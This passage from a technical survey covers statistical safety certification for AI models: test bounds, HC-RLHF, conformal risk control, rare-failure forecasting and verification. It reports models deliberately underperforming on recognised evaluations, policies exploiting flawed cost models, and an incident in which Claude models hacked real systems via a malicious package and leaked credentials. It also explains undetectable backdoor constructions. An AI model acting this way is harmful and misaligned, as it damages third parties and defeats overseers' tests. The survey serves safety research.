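| Lotfi and colleagues (2024) | Log loss on new tokens in training contexts | LLaMA2, up to 70 billion weights | New contexts; full-precision weights |
| Finzi and colleagues | Log loss on new tokens in training contexts | Pythia, below 12 billion weights | New contexts; full-precision weights |
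| Zhu and colleagues | Accuracy on new problems | Qwen3.5-4B with a tiny update | 3% to 16% of the teacher's accuracy; tasks without an automatic checker |
| Lamb and colleagues | Judge's average error | Fine-tuned safety judges | Changes to the monitored model or its prompts |
| Madras and colleagues | Average labelling error | Gemini 2.0 Flash with a chosen prompt | Any training of the weights |
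| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal | Log loss on new sequences | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B | A tighter direct test; an extra assumption about features |
| Bazinet and colleagues | Average classification loss | Unmodified DistilBERT and GPT-2 classifiers | Extra unlabelled data; a separate stand-in |

None of these results bounds harm. A model that accurately predicts instructions for making a poison has a low log loss, and a model that solves mathematics problems may still mislead people about other things. Zhu and colleagues' theorem could in principle bound harm, because it applies to any score with a limited range. A designer could replace the reward with a penalty of 1 for each harmful answer, but would need a program that reliably recognises harmful answers.

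Even with such a program, the guaranteed upper limit would be fairly high. If the program found no harmful answers to the 2.5 million database problems, the sharper form of the PAC-Bayes bound, with the same 7,987-bit update, would give a limit of about 0.22%, or 2,200 harmful answers per million.

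## Can held-out tests certify safety at any model size?

Nearly all of that 0.22% limit comes from the size of the model's update, 7,987 bits. If the 2.5 million problems had played no part in training, the size of the update would not affect the limit. Finding no harmful answers would then limit the true rate of harmful answers to about 1.2 per million with 95% confidence, rather than 2,200 per million.

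This is a *held-out test bound*. The developer finishes the model, then collects m fresh examples and scores the model on each. Because the model can no longer change, its scores are independent draws from one distribution, and the only uncertainty is sampling error. An opinion poll works the same way, since its accuracy depends on how many people answer and not on how they made up their minds. If every score lies between a and b, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

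true average ≤ measured average + (b − a) √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ).

For a classifier with a billion parameters, the bound based on 50,000 training photographs allowed a gap of more than 33,000 percentage points. With 50,000 fresh photographs and δ = 0.05, the largest gap allowed is about 0.55 points, and it would be the same for a classifier with a trillion parameters.

### What the test leaves out

A held-out test measures how often a model fails but doesn't show why it succeeds. A classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them would pass if the test photographs also showed cows on grass. A compression bound at least links low error to a short description that fits the data. A held-out result also applies only to the exact model tested, so a developer who fine-tunes the model needs a new test.

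Reusing a test weakens it. Suppose a developer has 1,000 models that each give harmful answers to 1% of prompts, and tests them all on the same 1,000 prompts. The models average ten harmful answers, but if their errors are independent, the best-scoring one will probably give no more than two. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that choosing the most promising candidate this way favours estimates that understate the risk.

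If the developer lists the models before testing, the bound for a choice among N classifiers accounts for reusing the test set. With 1,000 models and 50,000 examples, the gap grows only from 0.55 to 1.0 points. Reuse widens the gap much more if the developer revises the model after each result, because the test set gradually becomes training data. Even if each test reveals only "pass" or "fail", 1,000 rounds could lead to any of about 2^1000 models, which raises the gap to 8.3 points.

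### The Seldonian framework

Thomas and colleagues (2019) built a held-out test into the learning algorithm itself, in what they call the *Seldonian framework*. The user supplies a measure of unsafe behaviour, g, which is positive when a model is unsafe, and a permitted failure probability, δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

probability that g(returned model) ≤ 0 is at least 1 − δ.

A typical Seldonian algorithm has four steps:

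1. Split the data into a candidate set and a safety set.
2. Train a candidate model on the candidate set, by any method.
3. Use the safety set to compute an upper bound on the candidate's g that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most zero. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

The algorithm can return an unsafe model only if the upper bound falls below the true value of g, which happens with probability at most δ. This argument doesn't depend on the model's size or how it was trained. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier paper on the framework, also applies it to methods that tune a controller with Gaussian processes while avoiding unsafe states.

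The framework treats "no solution found" as safe by definition, so the user needs an acceptable fallback, such as keeping the current model. This fallback plays the same role as a safe baseline policy.

The probability δ applies to each run of the algorithm, not to each model it returns. If training produced only unsafe candidates and δ were 0.1, up to one run in ten could return a model, and every returned model would be unsafe. A developer who reran the algorithm until a model passed would eventually deploy an unsafe one. Limiting the total risk over ten attempts to 0.1 requires a δ of 0.01 for each attempt.

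### A safety test for language models

Many developers train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare pairs of replies, and a *reward model* learns to score the preferred replies higher. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to earn high scores. In Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, people also judge which reply is more harmful, and a separate *cost model* learns from those comparisons. Training maximises average reward subject to a limit τ on average cost, as in a CMDP where each episode is a single reply, but it doesn't guarantee that the finished model meets the limit.

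Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a Seldonian safety test and called the result HC-RLHF. During training, the method adds a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to its average, so that the candidate has some margin when it reaches the test. The finished candidate then answers m prompts from the safety set, and the method computes

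upper bound = average cost + t × s / √m,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t comes from Student's t-distribution. With δ = 0.1 and the 4,000 safety prompts that Chittepu and colleagues used, t is about 1.28. If costs ranged from −20 to 20 with a standard deviation of 5, the test would add about 0.10 to the average. Hoeffding's inequality, which the paper gives as an alternative, would add 0.68.

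The t-test gives a smaller margin because it assumes that the average cost follows a normal distribution. This is approximately true for large samples, but the approximation can be very poor. Suppose a model's replies each have a cost of −0.01, except for one in 10,000 with a cost of 200. Its true average is about 0.01, which is over a limit of zero. But there is a 67% chance that 4,000 prompts produce none of the high-cost replies and the model passes, even though the user asked for a failure probability of at most 10%.

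Chittepu and colleagues trained three small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters (Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B), but measured a failure rate only for the smallest. In 30 runs with 1,000 training examples and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model that was unsafe according to the cost model. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 9.5%, just below the 10% allowed by δ. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test catches unsafe ones.

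Chittepu and colleagues compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Llama3.2-3B at five cost limits, from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The researchers ran each method only once per limit and acknowledge that this isn't enough to establish a failure rate.

A GPT-4 model also compared replies to 100 new prompts. For Llama3.2-3B, it rated HC-RLHF's reply less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%, with the rest tied. HC-RLHF therefore seems to improve safety on average, but the improvement looks much less uniform in GPT-4's ratings than in those of the cost model, which classified about 99% of HC-RLHF's replies as safe.

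The theorem limits the average score of a learned cost model on prompts from the same source as the safety set. It covers only the finished model. Like a CMDP budget, it allows a few very harmful replies if the others score well enough. RAD, a later method from Chittepu and colleagues, constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

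### Certificates for robot policies

Robot failures are often easier to score, because a simulator can detect every collision. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) treats a whole environment, such as an obstacle course, as one example. It assumes that training environments are independent draws from the same source as future ones. The designer can simulate any policy in any stored environment, and can therefore score every candidate on the same data.

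PAC-Bayes bounds therefore apply to policies too, as long as the robot draws its policy at random from the learned distribution. All the guarantees below hold with 99% probability.

| Policies | Data for the bound | Guaranteed success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 simple steering rules for a ground robot | 1,000 simulated obstacle courses | 87.9% | About 91% |
| 100 simple steering rules for a drone | 1,000 simulated obstacle courses | 88.6% | 18 of 20 real flights |
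| A neural network for grasping | 2,000 simulated objects | 70.6% | 82.0% of 1,000 new objects |

The 87.9% figure applies to steering rules with two adjustable numbers each, not to a neural network, and still allows a collision on about one course in eight. The grasping policy uses a neural network, but most of it came from an existing image classifier, and training changed only the last three layers. Its guarantee was further from its measured performance than the guarantee for the steering rules was.

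For the grasping network, a held-out test gives a stronger guarantee than the PAC-Bayes bound. By Hoeffding's inequality, the results on the 1,000 new objects guarantee a success rate of at least 77.2% with the same 99% probability. But the PAC-Bayes bound needs no extra objects, and training to minimise it seems to have improved the policy. An otherwise identical network trained without the penalty succeeded on about 78% of test objects. Majumdar and colleagues also extend their bound to environments that differ from the training ones by a known amount, and guarantee 80.3% success after training on 5,000 obstacle courses.

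In *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) apply similar bounds to fully neural policies. They train a simulated walking robot, freeze its policy and record 100 episodes. They then train a second network to predict the total reward the policy will earn from a given state, with later rewards counting for less. The certificate bounds the error of these predictions, but not how often the robot falls.

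To get a tight bound from so little data, Tasdighi and colleagues divide the episodes into six groups, the smallest with 3 episodes and the largest with 50. The predictor from each group becomes the prior for the next. At each stage,

new bound = bound on (new error − ½ × previous error) + ½ × previous bound.

The difference between two similar predictors' errors varies less than either error alone, so fewer examples are needed to bound it. For fully trained policies on Ant, a four-legged robot, the normalised prediction error on new episodes was about 0.04 and the bound about 0.07. The bounds were much looser for partly trained policies. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, one bound was 2.85, while the measured error was 0.155.

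The theorem assumes independent examples, but states from the same episode are closely related. Tasdighi and colleagues keep only every third or fifth state. This reduces the dependence but doesn't remove it, so the certificates are approximate. A test that counted each episode once would avoid this dependence and could measure falls directly. If the robot completed all 100 episodes without falling, its chance of falling in a new episode would be at most 3%, with 95% confidence.

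### Making a fixed model more cautious

A developer whose model fails a safety test may still be able to use it more cautiously. *Conformal risk control*, a method from Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), chooses how cautious a system needs to be. Suppose a language model summarises medical records, and a filter deletes every sentence whose evidence score is below a threshold λ. Let the loss be 1 if an unsupported sentence survives in the summary, and 0 otherwise. Raising λ only deletes more sentences, so it can never increase the loss. With n labelled records, the method picks the smallest λ for which

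(L₁(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on record i. The expected loss on a new record is then at most α. With 999 records and a target of 5%, at most 49 summaries may contain an unsupported sentence. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the worst possible result on the new record.

The proof requires the new record to be *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the records is equally likely. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of labelled records, so a hospital with an unlucky set could have an error rate above 5%.

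*CARE* (2026) uses this theorem to limit false statements in medical summaries, and a different procedure to limit omissions. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) applies conformal risk control to a safety measure without access to the language models' weights. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the guarantee from the average loss to the average over the worst cases.

These methods cannot turn a poor model into a useful one. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates how often a model must decline to answer. Suppose a model would be wrong on a share μ of all inputs, and the developer wants errors in at most a share α of its answers. If the model answers a share p, the errors it makes come to at most αp, and the errors it avoids by staying silent come to at most 1 − p. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which means that the model must decline at least

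(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of all inputs. On a task that involves finding names in news text, a model with 72 billion parameters had an error of 24%. To meet a 10% target, it must decline at least 15.6% of inputs. A 3-billion-parameter model with an error of 42% must decline at least 35.6%. The number of parameters matters here only because the larger model makes fewer mistakes.

Kotte tested six models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets, for 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target. With targets stricter than 20%, Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 of them and the best method certified 80. Each certificate holds with 90% probability, even though the method tries many thresholds on the same data, because it starts with the most cautious threshold and stops at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can therefore be certified only if the first unsafe one in the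 sequence passes by chance. When the labelled data came from a different dataset, the models missed the target in 14 of 16 cases.

Prinster and colleagues use conformal risk control to limit how far a new policy can depart from a safe one. The developer records the safe policy's answers and any harm they caused, then reweights each answer by

probability under the new policy / probability under the safe policy.

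An answer that the new policy gives four times as often therefore counts four times. The method caps this ratio and uses the recorded answers to find how high the cap can be. Harm may not rise steadily with the cap, so Prinster and colleagues extended the theorem to losses that can go up and down, under an added assumption of stability. In tests on medical questions, applying the extended theorem kept the share of false claims within the target and retained more true claims than existing methods.

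For long replies, this ratio can become extreme. If the new policy makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely, the whole reply becomes about 21,000 times as likely. A strict cap on the ratio would then make the new model behave much like the old one.

### What if the cost model is wrong?

In HC-RLHF, the safety test uses new prompts but scores the replies with the same cost model that the candidate was trained to satisfy. If reinforcement learning finds harmful replies that the cost model scores as harmless, the candidate will probably give similar replies in the test and pass. Chittepu and colleagues describe this problem for reward models, where scores can keep rising while the quality of the replies falls.

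The zero point of the cost scale is another problem. The cost model learns only from comparisons, through the formula

probability that people judge reply A more harmful than reply B = 1 / (1 + e^(cost of B − cost of A)).

Adding 5 to every cost leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons can't determine which replies should have a cost above zero. Safe RLHF adds training terms that raise the costs of harmful replies and lower those of harmless ones, but HC-RLHF leaves these terms out. A limit of τ = 0 therefore doesn't correspond to any particular level of harm until someone checks the scores against human judgements.

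Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give a test that allows for the grader's errors. It needs a large set of replies graded by a language model and a small set that people have labelled too. If the judge flags a share TPR of the harmful replies and a share FPR of the harmless ones, then

share flagged = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × share that are harmful.

A judge that misses half of all harmful replies and never raises a false alarm would flag only 1% of replies when 2% are harmful. To certify that at most a share α of replies are harmful, the developer checks that the share flagged is clearly below FPR + (TPR − FPR)α, where TPR is the share of harmful replies the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless replies it flags. The test lowers this threshold to allow for uncertainty in the estimates of TPR and FPR.

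False alarms make this difficult when harm is rare. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% flags 5% of replies from a perfectly harmless model, and 5.85% from one that is harmful 1% of the time. A small error in the estimated FPR can hide this difference. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when a test that uses the judge is more powerful than one that uses only human labels. By their formula, this judge helps certify that the harm rate is below 25% when the true rate is 20%. For a limit of 1% and a true rate of 0.5%, human labels alone work better unless the judge's FPR is below about 0.2%.

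Feng and colleagues tried the method on replies from Alpaca-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. When the judge was reliable, the method clearly outperformed human labels alone. *Prediction-powered inference*, which corrects the judge's average score by its average error on the human-labelled replies, usually did better still. The proof behind Feng and colleagues' test relies on a normal approximation, which they warn may be inaccurate for rare failures. They also warn against using the same labels to choose a judge and to measure its errors.

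A developer could also do without a cost model. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes small random changes to a policy and uses human feedback to estimate directly which changes improve it. If the starting policy is safe and the constraints meet a regularity condition, the safety guarantee covers every policy used during training, as in zero-violation learning. But both this method and the corrected tests rely on human judgements being correct, and people often disagree about whether a reply is harmful.

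## Why do rare, shifted and adversarial failures escape?

Even if people always agreed about which replies are harmful, a held-out test would put an upper bound only on the average rate of harm for inputs from the same source. A failure can escape because it is too rare to appear in the sample, because the inputs change after the test, or because someone deliberately looks for an input that causes it.

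### How many clean tests does a rare failure need?

If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the probability that n independent tests show no failure is (1 − p)^n. With 95% confidence, a clean result rules out any p for which this probability is below 5%. The remaining values satisfy (1 − p)^n ≥ 0.05, which gives

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses them all, its rate of harmful answers to such requests is at most 0.57%. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same reasoning to reinforcement-learning policies. About 45 episodes without a failure show, with 90% confidence, that a policy's failure rate is at most 5%.

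The table shows how many failure-free examples it takes to certify a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The compression bounds use the 7,726-bit update that Zhu and colleagues trained for mathematics.

| Bound | Formula for the number of examples | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test, rule of three | ln 20 / p | 30,000 |
| Held-out test, Hoeffding's inequality | ln 20 / 2p² | 150 million |
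| Compression bound for zero training errors | (B ln 2 + 2 ln B + ln 20) / p | 54 million |
| Compression bound, square-root form | (B ln 2 + 2 ln B + ln 20) / 2p² | 270 billion |

With B = 7,726 bits, the expression in brackets is about 5,376, while ln 20 is about 3, so compression bounds need about 1,800 times as many examples as held-out tests. The square-root forms multiply the number needed by another 5,000, because they allow for scores that vary as much as possible, but the scores of a model that almost never fails hardly vary. The last figure can also be calculated from the 7.7-point penalty with 456,285 problems. Reducing that penalty to 0.01 points means dividing it by 770, which takes 770², or about 590,000, times as many problems.

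To have a good chance of passing, a model must fail much less often than the limit allows. One that fails on 1 input in 20,000, half the permitted rate, would still have about a 78% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 tests.

Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should shift the odds between two possible harm rates. If a model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 520 clean prompts reduce the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, they reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

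Developers of popular models need far lower failure rates. At a billion requests a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100,000 failures a day. To expect no more than one failure a day, a developer needs a rate of one in a billion, which takes about three billion clean tests to establish. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the same figure for ordinary software. A developer needs fewer tests if they can rule out failures on most inputs by other means. If all possible failures lie in a region that contains 1% of inputs, about 30 million clean tests within that region are enough.

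Butler and Finelli described the same problem in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Designers of systems such as aircraft controls wanted failure probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure on a single copy of such a system, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

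Butler and Finelli also asked whether testers could fix bugs as they found them and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. At ten inputs per second, the target failure probability was 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would reach that target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

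Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing becomes practical for a system that handles few inputs and can run much faster than real time. Developers can likewise speed up testing by running many copies of a language model at once, but a person or a program still has to grade the answers, and an automatic grader's false alarms can easily outnumber failures this rare.

### Can tests predict failures rarer than those they show?

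A model can give many different replies to the same query, so a test can estimate how likely a harmful reply is instead of checking only one reply. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour. It then forecasts the highest such probability among a much larger number of queries.

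The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and assumes that for high scores

ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b,

where a and b are constants. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. According to extreme value theory, the largest values in random samples tend, under fairly general conditions, towards one of three distributions. The straight line corresponds to one of them, the Gumbel distribution, and the researchers give separate reasons for expecting elicitation scores to follow it.

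In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query by the same factor, where p is the probability that the query elicits the behaviour. If the worst of 100 queries has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴, the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is then about 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, even though p was at most 1 in 10,000 for every query tested.

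Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

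These forecasts require the test queries to come from the same distribution as the queries the model receives in use, and the ten highest scores to represent the whole tail. Suppose one query in 50,000 is in a language in which the model's refusals don't work. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none of them, in which case the fitted line would not reflect the problem. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the type of query or attackers who adapt to the model.

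Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate how often a specified failure occurs on given prompts. Their method needs the model both before and after safety fine-tuning. It makes the failure more common by reversing the effect of the fine-tuning on each token's probability:

ln p_α = ln p_before + α (ln p_before − ln p_after) − normalising term.

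The model is the fine-tuned one at α = −1 and the original at α = 0, and higher values move it further away from the fine-tuning. In one example, the task was to write code that compares two secret strings without revealing anything through its running time. The fine-tuned model typically made no mistakes in 2,000 attempts, but at α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed. ALE can also use the token probabilities of those failures to work out how steeply the logarithm of the failure rate rises with α, and then extend a straight line back to α = −1.

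For 37 of 41 targets, the estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. With about 1,000 labelled samples, the method could estimate rates as low as 10⁻⁵, which can take hundreds of thousands of samples to measure directly. But nothing guarantees that the line stays straight. An error of 0.2 in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of three over the 5.5 units from α = 4.5 to α = −1. Amplification may also fail to reproduce some forms of the failure. Both methods are useful for estimating risk, but neither gives an upper limit that holds with a stated probability.

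### What happens when the inputs change?

Let P be the distribution of inputs in the test and Q the distribution of inputs in use. If the model fails on input x with probability f(x), its failure rate in use is

Σ Q(x) f(x) = Σ P(x) [Q(x)/P(x)] f(x) ≤ W × failure rate in the test,

where W is the largest value of the *density ratio* Q(x)/P(x). If no input is more than twice as common in use as in the test, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 can rise to at most 1 in 5,000.

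However, W can be very large even when each input changes only slightly. Suppose a medical assistant reads every weight as kilograms. One test prompt in 10,000 gives the patient's weight in pounds, and the assistant recommends the wrong dose for those prompts and no others. A hospital that always records weights in pounds then starts using it. Each prompt differs from a typical test prompt only in a number and a unit, but W is 10,000, so the bound on the failure rate is 100%, and the assistant does get every dose wrong. If the test had contained no weights in pounds, W would be infinite.

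Another bound depends on the share of prompts that change. If a share s comes from a new source and the rest still follow P, the failure rate can rise by at most s. This is reassuring when failures are common, but not when they are rare. If 1% of prompts change, a failure rate of 0.01% can rise to about 1%, a hundred times higher.

A developer who knows W can compensate by running more tests, because n tests without a failure limit the failure rate in use to about 3W/n. If W is 100, certifying a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 takes three million such tests. But nobody can establish W for free text by sampling, because a phrase missing from a million test prompts might be slightly more common in use or a million times more common.

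Running a new test on the new inputs is usually simpler. Zhu and colleagues tested their four fine-tuned models on each other's subjects. As in any held-out test, the size of the update did not affect the bound. In nine of 12 combinations, the fine-tuned model's guaranteed accuracy was higher than the original model's accuracy. But each combination required its own graded problems, which a developer can collect only after learning what the new inputs are.

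### How an agent shifts its own inputs

An agent can cause a distribution shift without any change in its users or surroundings, because its actions determine what it observes next. For example, recordings of a careful human driver mostly show the car near the centre of its lane. If a driving policy trained on them lets the car drift towards the edge, it must act in a situation that the recordings hardly cover, where it may make a larger mistake.

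Suppose that at each of 1,000 steps, the policy has a 1-in-10,000 chance of making a mistake in the situations the human would encounter. On the recordings, it makes an average of 0.1 mistakes per trip. When it drives by itself, one mistake could take it into unfamiliar situations where it gets every remaining step wrong. The expected number of mistakes is then at most

(1,000 + 999 + … + 1) / 10,000 ≈ 50 per trip,

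which is 500 times as many as on the recordings.

Testing the agent on complete trips avoids this problem, since each trip includes the consequences of the agent's own mistakes. But this only works if the test environment responds to the agent as the real world would, and if the agent does not behave differently because it is being tested. Kaur notes that models can deliberately perform worse on evaluations they recognise. Such a model's behaviour depends on whether it recognises that it is being tested, which differs between the test and the real world.

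### A test with a false premise

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which a misconfiguration connected Claude models to the real internet during hacking exercises. The models had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target, and their instructions described a simulation without internet access.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used one system's leaked credentials to enter a real security company's database. These actions would have harmed nobody in a simulation, so a cost function written for the exercise could reasonably have assigned them zero cost. A proof that average cost stayed within budget would still have been correct, but only for the simulation.

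The false premise doesn't fully explain what the models did. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) treated the first three cases as mainly operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased. When it reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

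A model's average rate of severe failures over millions of transcripts can be tiny even if it usually misbehaves in one unusual situation. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe as the four incidents, which involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million transcripts. But when the company recreated the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic's tests before release had never included an exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no solution within its permitted scope. The company is cautious about the new results because the recreated exercise really was a simulation.

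### What if someone chooses the input?

An average failure rate measures how often random inputs cause failures, but an attacker can submit the same harmful input every time. If a model fails on one text in 10³⁰, no feasible number of random tests would reveal it, yet the model fails 100% of the time for an attacker who has found that text. The attacker's distribution Q puts all its weight on that single text x, so the density ratio W is 1/P(x) and the bound is vacuous.

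Developers can search for such inputs by *red-teaming* their models. Kaur considers a red team that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One unsuccessful campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to have the same effect, if the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 for an unsafe model and 1 in 2,000 for a safe one. But if the red team succeeded equally often against safe and unsafe models, its failure would be no evidence of safety. These success rates are hard to know, and a future attacker may use a method that the red team didn't try.

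### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some failures are impossible to find efficiently without a secret key. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

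The first construction uses a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored classifier checks the details of each application for a hidden valid signature. If it finds one, it gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the original classifier.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that someone who lacks the key and can only query the original and backdoored classifiers cannot efficiently find even one input on which they differ. The backdoored classifier therefore passes essentially any held-out test or red-team exercise that the original passes. The proof assumes that nobody can efficiently forge digital signatures, an assumption that much of internet security also relies on.

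An inspector who could read the classifier's code might notice the signature check. A second construction can't be detected even by an inspector who sees all the weights and training data, but it works only for certain simple networks, including those with one hidden layer of randomly drawn ReLU units. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, but replaces the random starting numbers with ones that contain a secret pattern. Detecting this pattern would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve.

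This result limits any method of certifying *robustness*, the property that small changes to an input can't change the answer. Suppose a training method always produces robust classifiers, but someone can add an undetectable backdoor that makes every input vulnerable. An efficient certifier that approved all the robust classifiers and rejected all the vulnerable ones would detect the backdoor, which is impossible. Any efficient certifier must therefore approve some vulnerable classifiers or reject some robust ones.

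*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the second construction needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, so it does not apply to pre-trained models. A later method covers language models but relies on *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which hides how a program works but is still far too slow for practical use.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input and whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The backdoor is a secret vector that barely changes the output when added to any input, so two different images could produce nearly the same output. Even unlimited computing power would hardly help an inspector detect the tampering, because ordinary networks of this kind also have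 such pairs of inputs. Without the secret vector, nobody can find these pairs efficiently.

Attackers who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data are more limited. Kaneko (2026) shows in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a training procedure that installs a backdoor this way has learned to recognise the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure to get a detector. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install the backdoor either. Experiments with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. However, the defender's examples must include inputs that set off the backdoor, and an attacker can make these very hard to find.

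Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that don't require detecting a backdoor. Adding random noise to every input can disrupt the attacker's small changes, but the defender has to know roughly how large those changes are, and too much noise makes the classifier useless. The company could instead prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed training procedure with genuinely random numbers. This would rule out their second construction, but only if the customer can specify the whole procedure in advance. A bank may be hiring the company because it doesn't know how to specify one.

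## Can the network, or software around it, be verified instead?

Tests examine only a sample of inputs, and an attacker needs just one input that the sample missed. *Neural network verification* instead proves a statement about every input in a given set. The verifier can read all the weights of a finished network, whereas a learning agent has to discover the weights by trial, which is why even a single ReLU could defeat the agent's safety proof.

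A specification for a network consists of a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. For an image classifier, the set might contain every picture that differs from one photograph of a stop sign by at most 1/255 of the brightness range in each colour value. The condition might be that the network labels every one of these pictures "stop sign".

### Passing bounds through the layers

Suppose the delivery robot brakes when it drifts away from the centre of a corridor. Its braking network has one input, the distance x from the centre line in metres (negative on the left), and two ReLUs:

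h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), braking force y = h₁ + h₂.

To keep parcels from sliding off, y must not exceed 1.5 for any x between −1 and 1.

The simplest method passes ranges through the network. If x lies between −1 and 1, then h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because it allows both ReLUs to output 1 at once, although at least one of them outputs 0 for any x.

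A better method keeps track of x. Between −1 and 1, the graph of a ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its end points, so

h₁ ≤ (1 + x)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2.

Adding the two lines cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the specification and is also the exact maximum.

In deeper networks, the straight lines leave some slack at every layer, and the slack accumulates. The verifier can then split the problem into cases. When x is positive, the first ReLU is on and the second is off, so the network is exactly linear. The same is true when x is negative, with the ReLUs reversed. But every ReLU that could be either on or off may double the number of cases. *Reluplex* (Katz and colleagues, 2017) proves that the general problem is NP-complete. It also studies ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which allows up to 2 × 10⁹⁰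 cases, although good bounds eliminate nearly all of them. One specification is that the network never advises that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

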